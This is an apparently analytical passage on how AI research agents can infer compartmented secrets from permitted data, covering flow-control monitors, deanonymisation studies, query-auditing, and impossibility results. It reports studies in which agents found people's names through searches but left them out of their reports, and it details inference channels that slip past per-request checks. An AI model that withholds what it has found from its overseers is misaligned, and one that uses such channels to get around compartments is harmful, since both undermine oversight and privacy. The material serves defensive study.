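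The MITRE controller would do better with the right rule. Suppose the lab has given it a rule that the filtering job, the rise in mathematics and the layout function together imply the recipe. The controller releases the logs, bookings and scores and adds them to E(open). When agent R requests the shared code, the controller finds that the code would complete an inference to something labelled P, so it leaves out the layout function. Without the rule, it would release everything, just as flow control does.

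The MITRE controller is weaker than flow control when a leak is hard to identify from its content. If agent P reads the recipe and then puts the hint "lean harder on the journals" into a comment in the open code, flow control blocks the edit because agent P has read the recipe. The MITRE controller would have to detect that the hint concerns the recipe to block it.

| | MITRE controller | Flow control for agents |
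|---|---|---|
| What it records | Everything released at each level | What each agent or action has drawn on |
| What the owner must supply | Labels and rules of inference | Labels and rules about where data may go |
| Paraphrase of a HIGH file | Caught if a rule recognises it | Caught without such a rule |
| HIGH conclusion from LOW data | Caught if a rule predicts it | Missed |
| Harmless work after reading a HIGH file | May be released | Restricted until someone approves it |

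The lab's open files are an exception to flow control. Under Meadows's strict labelling rule, the scores and bookings would be labelled P because they depend on the recipe. Agent R can read them because the lab decided they were harmless enough to share. That decision opened the inference channel before any agent requested a file.

A dependency graph could still help the lab enforce rules about combinations. One rule could block any read that would bring the bookings, scores and code together in one agent's history, much as the Chinese Wall does for competing companies' data. PCAS could enforce this rule without the rule having to state why the combination is dangerous. Tallam credits PCAS with a way to check authorisation at every retrieval and to record whole workflows, but not with solving aggregation inference. That seems fair, because people still have to list the dangerous combinations.

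With the graph, the lab would also needlessly withhold less data than with E(L). The MITRE policy has to treat everyone at a level as one user, but a lab can see its agents' messages. If one copy of agent R reads the bookings and another reads the scores and code, their histories remain separate until one sends something to the other, and the lab could block that message instead of the earlier reads. PCAS normally records plain messages without requiring approval, so the lab would have to change that. It would also have to make sure the copies had no other way to communicate, such as a shared notes file outside the monitor.

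A controller could also check what agents write. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FLOWSEAL, which does something similar for personal assistants. It labels private records by source and intercepts every attempt to write or share. Where necessary, a separate model that can't see the conversation compares the proposed output with the protected records. Across eight attacks, the assistants leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. They completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence. In these tests the assistant already had the records, so it had nothing to infer.

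The lab could check everything agent R writes against the recipe, regardless of what the agent has read. This would catch a correct conclusion drawn from open files, if the agent wrote it down. But blocking only the text that matched would reveal the answer, as other refusals that depend on content do. If agent R wrote twelve notes, each proposing a different data mixture, the lab would have to hold back all twelve for review to avoid confirming the right one.

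## What has been measured in language model agents

Agent R is invented, but researchers have begun to test whether real language model agents infer protected information from sources they are allowed to use. The secret in these experiments is usually a person's identity or a value in a table, and very rarely a research method.

### Linking anonymous interviews to people

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. The interviewees included 125 scientists, who described a recent research project at length. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and had an agent with web search look for the publications. The agent found the publications for six of them. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee.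 Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

The agent used only ordinary searches of public pages. According to Li, the models' safeguards did not stop the agent because each step looked harmless. The read rule of an MLS database has the same weakness because it also checks one request at a time.

Li verified the matches by hand but could not measure how many the agent had missed, because the interviewees' names are not public. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by generating 822 interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had disclosed their identity on a Reddit forum. They tested fifteen model configurations, telling each one to name the interviewee. The five best were right in 47% to 48% of cases. Three models still named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without web search, relying on what they had learned in training.

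Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. Instructing the agents not to identify anyone cut their average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the agent's searches had already found the correct one. Similarly, if the example lab checked only agent R's reports, it could conclude that agent R had no information about the recipe when agent R had only left it out.

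Replacing true details with plausible false ones, much as a military cover story does, cut the success rate to 34.2%. Several models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

These rates do not apply to the general population, because everyone in the set had chosen to publish facts about themselves. The agents were also explicitly told to identify people, whereas agent R might deduce the recipe while working on something else.

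### When nobody asks for the secret

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents identify people during ordinary work. They built 180 cases, each with two tables of ten records, one of them anonymous. Exactly one person appears in both tables. In a third of the cases, the user asks a routine question that requires both tables, such as whether customers who write many reviews also spend more.

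Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of these routine cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. GPT-5's rate rose to 85% when the user instead asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, so it was already capable of making most of these links.

An instruction against identifying people reduced how often Claude 4.5 did so in the routine cases from 77% to 7%, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user named a particular person to look for, however, the same instruction cut completed tasks from 99% to 45%. The lab could tell agent R not to speculate about compartment P, but that might make agent R much less likely to complete its task if the task is to explain a rise in scores that compartment P caused.

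Finding one guaranteed match between two ten-row tables is easy, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents would perform on larger and messier data. In a separate test, Ko and colleagues repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released. They gave agents two of a customer's dated ratings, with errors added, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous customers had made them. With only general instructions in plain language, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, and a program that experts had designed for this attack was right 56% to 60% of the time, depending on its settings.

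### Protected values from permitted queries

Data agents, which turn plain-language requests into database queries, are vulnerable to attacks much like the trackers of the 1970s. Wang and colleagues tested six such systems. In one set of 25 tests, the user asked a series of permitted questions whose answers together could reveal protected data. In another 25, the user stated a single goal and left the agent to plan the queries.

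| System | Success when the user plans the queries | Success when the agent plans them |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source systems | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
| BigQuery (commercial) | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks (commercial) | 0% | 4% |

The success rate depended heavily on the language model when the agent did the planning. In one open-source system, it was 40% with DeepSeek-V3.2 but 4% to 8% with three other models.

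Each figure comes from 25 tests, so one test changes it by four percentage points. A failed test does not prove that the inference was too hard, because the agent may have refused to help or, as often happened with one system, failed to connect to the database. Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, so a success does not always mean that the agent recovered an exact value.

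*SAFENLIDB* measures how well models recognise a dangerous question, which is the auditor's job. Each model is given the structure of a database, a list of what it must protect and the earlier questions, and judges whether it can safely answer the next one. The paper reports results for thirteen models without special training on two tests. On the first test, of 932 cases, the best model was right 61.6% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. On the second, of 540 cases, which focuses on conversations with several questions, the best score was 79.4%.

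GPT-4o caught 92% of the attacks that used complementary queries in the second test, but only half of those that inferred a value from aggregates. Most methods became less accurate as the conversations grew longer. A small model trained for the task scored 64.4% and 84.6%, although its training data came from the same generator as the second test. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. For totals, the lab does not need to rely on a language model's judgement, because the linear-algebra audit catches every exact disclosure.

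### When each agent holds part of the data

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided the data among several agents. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second can match the numbers to purchases, and the third can match products to health conditions. An attacking agent questions each in turn and combines the answers to learn about a named customer's health.

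Patil and colleagues compared several defences across 119 scenarios. Some scenarios had a secret to protect, and others had a harmless question that also required several agents' data. In the simplest defence, each defending agent reasons only about its own table. In another, it also tries to infer the questioner's goal. In a third, the defenders share a record of past questions and answers, and any of them can veto an answer. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of secrets the defenders kept, and the second is the share of harmless questions the attacker could answer.

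| Defending model | Own table only | Anticipating the questioner | Shared record and veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With the simplest defence, ordinary mistakes could account for all of the apparent protection of secrets in Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Qwen3-32B, the attacker failed to obtain 31.1% of the secrets, but also failed on 31.1% of the harmless questions.

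The shared record works much like an auditor's pooled history. It let through more harmless questions than the defence that anticipated the questioner, while still protecting most of the secrets. Both stronger defences also gave the agents a list of the sensitive combinations, so they depend on someone having identified those combinations beforehand. The list may not help a weak model. Given the list and a record of their own past answers, GPT-5 kept 92.1% of its secrets, but Qwen3-32B kept only 29.8%.

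The attacker received a correct plan for each scenario, so the results estimate how much could leak to an attacker that already has such a plan. They do not show whether an agent would devise one unaided.

Limiting what each agent reveals may not be enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) mathematically analyzes agents that pass their results along a chain. Even if each agent's output reveals no more than a set amount about that agent's secret, the chain as a whole can reveal much more.

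An agent can also give away a secret through the questions it asks. In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a research agent uses a company's private documents and the public web, while an observer who sees only its web searches tries to infer the private facts. *MosaicLeaks* warns that searches which each look innocuous can together reveal those facts. If agent P looked up papers on filtering mathematical text and agent R could see the search history, agent R would have another clue to the recipe.

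### Facts that a model infers during training

An agent may have made an inference during training, before it opens any files. Treutlein and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each contained a small piece of evidence about an unstated fact. In one of their five tasks, the examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The trained model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

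Later researchers found that models could also describe behaviour they had learned from examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they are given later. In these experiments the researchers planted simple facts in small training sets, so the results don't show that a model would piece together a complicated method from a laboratory's files.

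However, if the example lab trained its next model on a year of open run logs, a new copy of agent R might already have learned the main idea of the recipe, even though its record of opened files would be empty.

### How an agent differs from a clerk at a terminal

Database researchers assumed a human attacker when they judged which attacks were practical. Denning thought some attacks would be difficult to plan by hand, and Binns suggested ignoring long inference paths because people were unlikely to notice them. Agents weaken both arguments. At the price Li reported, a thousand identification attempts would cost less than $500, and a thousand copies of an agent working in parallel could finish them in minutes.

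An agent also starts with far more outside knowledge than a clerk. In 166 of the 822 interviews that Wen and Li generated, the model Kimi K3 already had the right name in its first search query. It then used the web to check its guess. Without web access, Kimi K3 was still right more than 93% of the time when it expressed high confidence, but it expressed high confidence in only 6.5% of the names it proposed, compared with 21.1% when it could search.

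Unlike a clerk, agent R could also test its guesses by running experiments. None of these studies measured how much that would help.

In other ways, an agent is easier to govern than a clerk. Its operator can record every query, which is how Wen and Li discovered that agents had found names but not reported them. The operator can also clear an agent's context and repeat the task with one source removed, whereas nobody can make a clerk forget a source. Finally, the operator decides which tools and files the agent can use. Kimi K3, for example, named at least 47% of interviewees with web search and at most 28% without it.

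These advantages have limits. When an agent's first search already contains the right name, the log doesn't show where the name came from. Clearing the context doesn't remove what the model learned in training or any notes it saved elsewhere. Cutting off an agent's access to a file has little effect if another copy of the agent has already passed on the contents.

### From identities to research methods

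The studies of personal data are good evidence that agents draw protected conclusions by combining permitted sources, sometimes without anyone asking them to. A laboratory cannot use these studies to estimate how often an agent would reconstruct a research method.

One reason is that the answer to an identification task is usually public somewhere. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the agents in Wen and Li's study named that person in 91.2% of cases, so the main difficulty was finding the relevant page. No public page gives the example lab's recipe. A name is also either right or wrong, while agent R could correctly infer that the recipe uses mathematical papers without knowing the proportions or the filtering rules.

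There is a little direct evidence about methods. An agent's hidden skills are its private instructions for particular kinds of task. *Daydreaming* (2026) reports that an outsider could recover much of what these skills do from the results of ordinary tasks alone. But *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), in which agents tried to reproduce thirteen astrophysics papers from *Nature*, found that eleven had gaps that prevented a single, fully specified route to the result.

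In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents given anonymised code and data from published studies rarely recovered the studies' titles or authors. The test checked whether the agents had memorised the papers, and agents that could search the web might have done better.

A laboratory could measure the risk to its own methods more directly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents' research ability by giving them questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and experts graded the resulting papers. The same approach would work for a method that a laboratory keeps in a compartment.

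The example lab could start forty fresh copies of agent R and give the open files to only twenty of them. Each copy would write its best guess about what had changed in the data recipe, and staff cleared for compartment P would grade the guesses. Suppose four of the copies without files and fourteen of those with files correctly named filtered mathematical papers. Outside knowledge alone would have produced the right answer 20% of the time, and the open files would have raised that to 70%.

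The lab should also let some copies train small models before they answer, because a test limited to reading would miss the evidence they could get from training. The lab would have to keep all forty transcripts and the grades away from the working copies of agent R.

### What the authorisation reviews leave unsolved

Reviews of agent permissions treat this kind of inference as an open problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, examined 89 sources and set out seven requirements for a sound system. They name two principal gaps, enforcement while an agent is running and limits on aggregation. They regard none of the underlying security principles as new, but know of no existing mechanism that handles the combination of problems agents create, such as unpredictable planning and tools discovered during a task.

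*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) recommends information-flow control to builders who can adopt only one advanced defence, because it is the only one in the survey that covers both leaks from combined sources and inferences across a session. But its labels would miss a recipe that an agent inferred entirely from open files. Lahjouji and Colaco also found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy.

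*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, lists inference across several retrievals among the threats it does not address, and suggests adding differential privacy in future. Differential privacy would still leave general facts exposed, such as the effect of a new training recipe.

Tallam calls aggregation inference unsolved in the general case and identifies three ways agents complicate the older problem. The sources an agent will use may not be known in advance. The recipient may not know which sources contributed to the result. A neural network combines the sources in a way that nobody has formally specified.

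The example lab could partly address the problem of sources, since it decides which files agent R can reach and can record which ones it reads. The neural network is a harder problem, for the same reason that query auditing works for totals but not for documents.

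## What has been proved impossible, and under which premises

Tallam calls aggregation inference "unsolved", which leaves open the possibility of a solution, but other researchers have proved that certain kinds of solution can't exist. Each proof depends on premises about the database, the reader and the owner's requirements, and research agents fit some of those premises better than others.

### No program can judge every case

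The general inference problem is to decide whether a given secret follows from given LOW data by given rules of inference. Thuraisingham showed in 1990 that this problem is unsolvable, or undecidable, which means that no program can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. A 2004 National Science Foundation grant summary cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion about privacy, treated as a form of the inference problem. The grant holders proposed to study how much computation the problem requires, which the summary calls the more important question.

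The standard proof of such a result starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If the rules of inference can describe a running program step by step, someone could store a program's starting state as LOW data, write its instructions as rules, and add a rule that the secret is true if the program stops. A LOW user could then infer the secret if and only if the program stops. A perfect inference checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

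Goguen and Meseguer had earlier described part of this limit when they remarked that a search may never end if there is no inference to find. If the secret does follow, a program that lists every conclusion in turn will eventually reach it. Logicians call such a question semidecidable. An owner who wants a certificate that the data are safe may never get one from this search, because it may not end when they are safe.

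The impossibility result depends on how expressive the rules are. Plain Datalog, the kind of language owners use to write PCAS's rules, can't create new objects, so a finite set of facts yields only finitely many conclusions and a search through them always ends.

### A computer called mars

Even a small database can contain enough information for a user to infer a secret. *An Equational Logic Based Approach to the Security Problem against Inference Attacks* (Ishihara, Morita et al., 2006) studies object-oriented databases, in which users retrieve data by calling stored procedures. In its example, a user may ask which computer an employee uses and which office an employee occupies, but not which room a computer is in, because the network's physical layout is top secret. The user learns that John uses a computer called mars and that his office is A626. The user also knows that the office procedure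 finds the employee's computer and returns the room that computer is in, so mars must be in A626.

If the owner instead hides which computer each employee uses and lets the user look up the other two facts, the inference fails. The user learns that John's office is A626 and that mars is in A626, but another computer, neptune, might be in the same room. Ishihara and colleagues count only conclusions that are always true, so they would classify this arrangement as secure. But a user who had visited the room and seen only one computer there could infer that John uses mars.

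A query is defined as secure if no database that fits the design would let the user work out its result from permitted queries. It has been proved that no program can decide this for every design. A program can't check the possible databases one at a time because there are infinitely many, and a procedure may call itself, for example to search for a manager by going from boss to boss.

They then offered a test that a program can always finish. It follows classes, such as "some computer" and "some room", instead of individual objects, such as mars and A626. For each procedure, it works out a set of classes that includes every class the result could belong to, and possibly some it couldn't. The test can therefore overestimate what the user can infer. The query is secure if this estimate doesn't include the secret, but may or may not be secure if it does.

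The test is exact in one restricted case, where neither the query nor any procedure uses the same input more than once. The office procedure qualifies because it passes the employee to one lookup and the result to another. A query that compared an employee's computer with the same employee's boss would not qualify, because it uses the employee twice. If the procedures meet the restriction but the queries don't, the problem is undecidable again.

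### Which demand to give up

An owner wants a checker that never approves a dangerous release, never rejects a safe one, and always finishes. When the rules are rich enough, undecidability means that no program can do all three. Ishihara and colleagues chose to let their checker reject some safe releases. A program that refuses everything also avoids dangerous releases and always finishes, so the practical question is how many safe releases a cautious checker rejects, which undecidability does not determine.

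A time limit alone doesn't make a checker cautious. Suppose the example lab lets a program search each file for inferences for one minute. If the search finds nothing, an inference may still exist, so releasing the file risks a leak. But refusing every such file would mean refusing nearly everything. The lab also needs a program that looks for proof that a file is safe, as the class-based test does.

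Undecidability is probably a less serious obstacle for research agents than it sounds. The proofs assume exactly stated rules of inference, which nobody can give for a language model. An agent also has limited time and memory. The lab can measure what fresh copies of agent R conclude from R's files. That experiment always ends, but it yields an estimate, not a proof, because another copy might notice something the tested copies missed.

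### What the reader already knows

The closed-world assumption removes a different difficulty by excluding outside knowledge. It covers seven of the eleven kinds of information that Ashby and colleagues list as usable for inference. They warn that an adversary will use much of the other four, which include specialist knowledge and common sense.

A general solution to the inference problem has been judged impossible because nobody can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. This is a judgement about what database owners can find out, and it is weaker than a theorem. It doesn't rule out a release designed to be safe whatever the reader knows.

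In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proved, in joint work with Moni Naor, that no useful release can meet this standard against every possible piece of side information, meaning anything the reader knows from elsewhere.

For example, suppose agent R has a note that run 10 scored 13.2 points above the average of the lab's first ten runs. The lab then publishes that average, 61.8. Neither the note nor the average alone reveals run 10's score, but R can add the two numbers to get 75.

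The proof generalizes this into a method for constructing harmful notes. If a release is useful, readers learn something from it that they couldn't have predicted, and that information can serve as a cipher key. Here the release is the total score, 618, and the key is its last two digits, 18. Somebody who knows run 10's score adds 18 to it, drops any hundreds, and gives agent R the result, 93, as the note. If every key from 00 to 99 seemed equally likely beforehand, the note is useless by itself, because any score could have produced it. Once the lab publishes the total, agent R subtracts 18 from 93 and gets the score, 75. Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent this, because the full proof shows how to extract a stable key from approximate figures.

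Published statistics can reveal a secret that isn't in the database. In Dwork's example, a person is known to be two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, so publishing average heights reveals that person's height, whether or not anyone measured them. In response to the theorem, differential privacy offers a weaker guarantee, limiting only the effect of any one record. The textbook chapter *Inference Control* dates differential privacy to the mid-2000s, when people had begun using search engines to identify individuals in supposedly anonymous film ratings and search logs.

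Agent R satisfies the theorem's first premise, because the lab shares its files so that agents will learn from them. The second premise is that the side information can be anything, including a note derived from the secret. Few agents will have a note encrypted with next week's scores, and the theorem does not establish how likely that is. It does rule out any guarantee that holds regardless of what the reader already knows.

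Milder side information is common in research. A published curve relating the share of mathematical text to test scores would help agent R estimate the recipe from a score. The lab can't remove such knowledge from the underlying model, and agent R can gain more by running experiments.

### One exception is enough

In *Inference in MLS database systems* (1996), Donald Marks of the US Department of Defense nevertheless presented a result as the first assurance that outside knowledge doesn't help users get around the controls.

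A single exception rules out any general argument from the open data to the secret, as with the two runs whose logs looked identical but whose recipes differed. Logicians call a pattern without exceptions a material implication. A materially implies B if there is no case in which A is true and B is false, even if A and B are unrelated. The owner therefore only has to search the data for material implications, and doesn't have to know what users know. Marks did this search with data mining techniques.

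Suppose the lab has completed forty runs and checks whether a filtering job before training gives the recipe away.

| | Secret recipe | Ordinary recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering job before training | 11 | 1 |
| No filtering job | 1 | 27 |

Both rows have exceptions, so the filtering job materially implies nothing about the recipe, and by Marks's result no chain of valid reasoning connects them. But if agent R sees a filtering job and guesses that the run used the secret recipe, it will be right for eleven runs in twelve, or 92%. For a run it knew nothing about, the same guess would be right 30% of the time. The lab could even create the exception on purpose by booking one unnecessary filtering job. It would then pass the test, but agent R's guess would be almost as accurate as before.

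Hale, Threet and Shenoi, whose work Ashby and colleagues summarise, tried to control inference from approximate rules such as "engineers have starting salaries of about 40K". The database's administrator specifies how precise an inference may be, and a program looks for chains of approximate rules that would yield something more precise. It then hides columns or blurs values to break those chains. Somebody still has to know the approximate rules for this to work.

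Marks's result that outside knowledge can't help is compatible with Dwork's result that it always might, because Marks's argument covers only general rules. The note that run 10 beat the average by 13.2 points is about one particular run, so Marks's argument doesn't cover it.

The argument also assumes that the secret is stored in the database, in a HIGH column that can be compared with the LOW ones, but a secret can be inferred just as well if nobody ever stored it. The lab could build a register that records whether each run used mathematical papers or rewards from a proof checker. Recording the wording of a filtering rule would be harder, and recording an idea that no run has yet tried would be impossible. Agent R's own experiments are also a problem for the argument, because inferences from their results don't start from anything in the table.

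Finally, a pattern without exceptions may be a coincidence, and such coincidences are normal when there are few records. In the original ten runs, only run 10 used the secret recipe. If the log has seven harmless yes/no fields, each as likely to be yes as no, there is a 93% chance that no other run matches run 10 on all seven. Run 10's combination of values then materially implies the secret recipe, though the two are unrelated. A cautious owner who hid every such pattern would hide most of the log.

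More runs would remove the coincidences. With a thousand runs on each recipe, each of the 128 possible combinations would cover about sixteen runs, nearly always including both recipes, and Marks's test would find nothing wrong with those fields. But having more runs also makes statistical inference work better. In the lab with that many runs, agent R learned from the average scores, even with noise added, that the secret recipe was worth about fifteen points.

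### What hardness does to a defender

Even where a program can always find the answer, it may take too long. UC Davis's project on inference detection describes the inference problem in general as NP-complete, giving the example of deciding whether two logical expressions are equivalent, and it doesn't attempt to detect every inference. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether two expressions differ.) The problem is decidable when the rules reduce to a fixed number of yes/no statements, because a program can try every combination of true and false. Thirty statements have about a billion combinations, which a computer can manage, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try.

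NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, as complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even if P differs from NP, existing solvers and neural networks might handle the problems people care about well. P might also equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

The consequences for a defender depend on which task is hard. Choosing the best labels to raise is NP-complete, but a suboptimal choice still closes every known channel and only withholds more data than necessary. Checking whether a set of answers exposes a value is also hard for yes/no data and for mixed totals and maxima, and an approximate check that misses disclosures can expose secret values. The auditor's approximations therefore have to err towards refusal, or the owner has to restrict users to questions that are easy to audit, such as totals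 alone.

These hardness results don't hinder an attacker much. A defender has to establish that no channel exists, while an attacker needs to find only one and may then need only a few subtractions to use it. Dobkin and colleagues' five-query attack can be done by hand in about a minute, however hard the target database is to audit. The lab also cannot rely on hardness as cryptographers do, because they choose keys at random from a family of problems they believe to be hard on average. The lab's inference problems come from its logs and bookings, which were not chosen for their difficulty.

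### A hypothesis that fell in October 2026

An NP-hardness proof doesn't establish how slow the best program must be. Researchers filled that gap by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero. Researchers who accepted it could often show that a related problem also needed exponential time.

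AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it drops below cn for any positive constant c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. The hardness results for auditing and labelling therefore can no longer rely on that hypothesis to imply exponential running time.

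They remain hardness results. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow explains that the statements researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. The new algorithm doesn't speed up every NP problem. It doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow doesn't expect people or machines to settle it in his lifetime.

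OpenAI's algorithm would not make an auditor at the example lab run any faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical solvers use.

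### Withholding everything the secret has touched

Meadows's strict labelling rule, known as the Basic Security Principle, is a defence that avoids all these obstacles. If every item's label is at least as high as the labels of the data that affect it, the LOW data are the same whatever the secret is. Reading them therefore can't help anyone tell one possible secret from another, regardless of skill or computing power. The owner needs no list of inference rules and doesn't have to solve a hard search problem.

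The principle even covers the encrypted note, if the lab applies it to notes as well as files. The number 93 depends on run 10's score, so the note would have to stay in compartment P with the score. The principle can't cover a hint that a former employee has already taken outside, and a harmless open figure might still unlock that hint.

The principle is hard to follow. Ashby and colleagues report that the number of potential inferences can be very large and that nobody can anticipate them all, so owners struggle to determine what affects what. Rules that span several labels cause particular trouble. Suppose the lab has 2,000 processors and a rule that total bookings can't exceed that number. Agent P has booked 1,500, and its bookings are now secret. When agent R asks for 800 and the system refuses, agent R learns that others have booked more than 1,200.

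The lab could raise the label of the data that agent R uses for booking, but then agent R could no longer book for itself. The lab could instead make the rule inaccessible to agent R and accept the booking, but then it would have promised processors that don't exist. Fixed quotas would avoid both problems. If each compartment always had 1,000 processors, a refusal would depend only on agent R's own bookings. But agent P would be 500 processors short, even in weeks when agent R's share was idle.

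Thuraisingham describes work by Chris Clifton, who used the theory of classification to calculate how much data an owner can release before a data-mining tool could draw reliable conclusions from it. The owner releases samples too small to learn from, but has to keep track of them because groups that receive different samples can pool them. Agent R could also enlarge its sample by training more runs. When Thuraisingham spoke about data mining and security in Melbourne in 1998, someone suggested that the only way to handle the inference problem was to release no samples at all. Thuraisingham replied in the later article that this could amount to denial of service, with owners withholding safe data.

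The owner can easily satisfy the principle by labelling everything HIGH and giving every user a HIGH clearance. Unauthorised inference is then impossible, because every user is authorised to see everything. Ashby and colleagues mention this method only to show what is wrong with it. For the example lab, it would mean abolishing the compartments.

With the compartments in place, agent R would lose access to almost everything under the principle, including the base model from run 10. It would have to develop its reinforcement learning method on an older model, and someone cleared for both compartments would have to test whether the method still worked on the new one. The principle would also keep the finished model from the lab's customers, because both secret methods shape every answer it gives. A lab that followed the principle strictly could therefore never sell the model.
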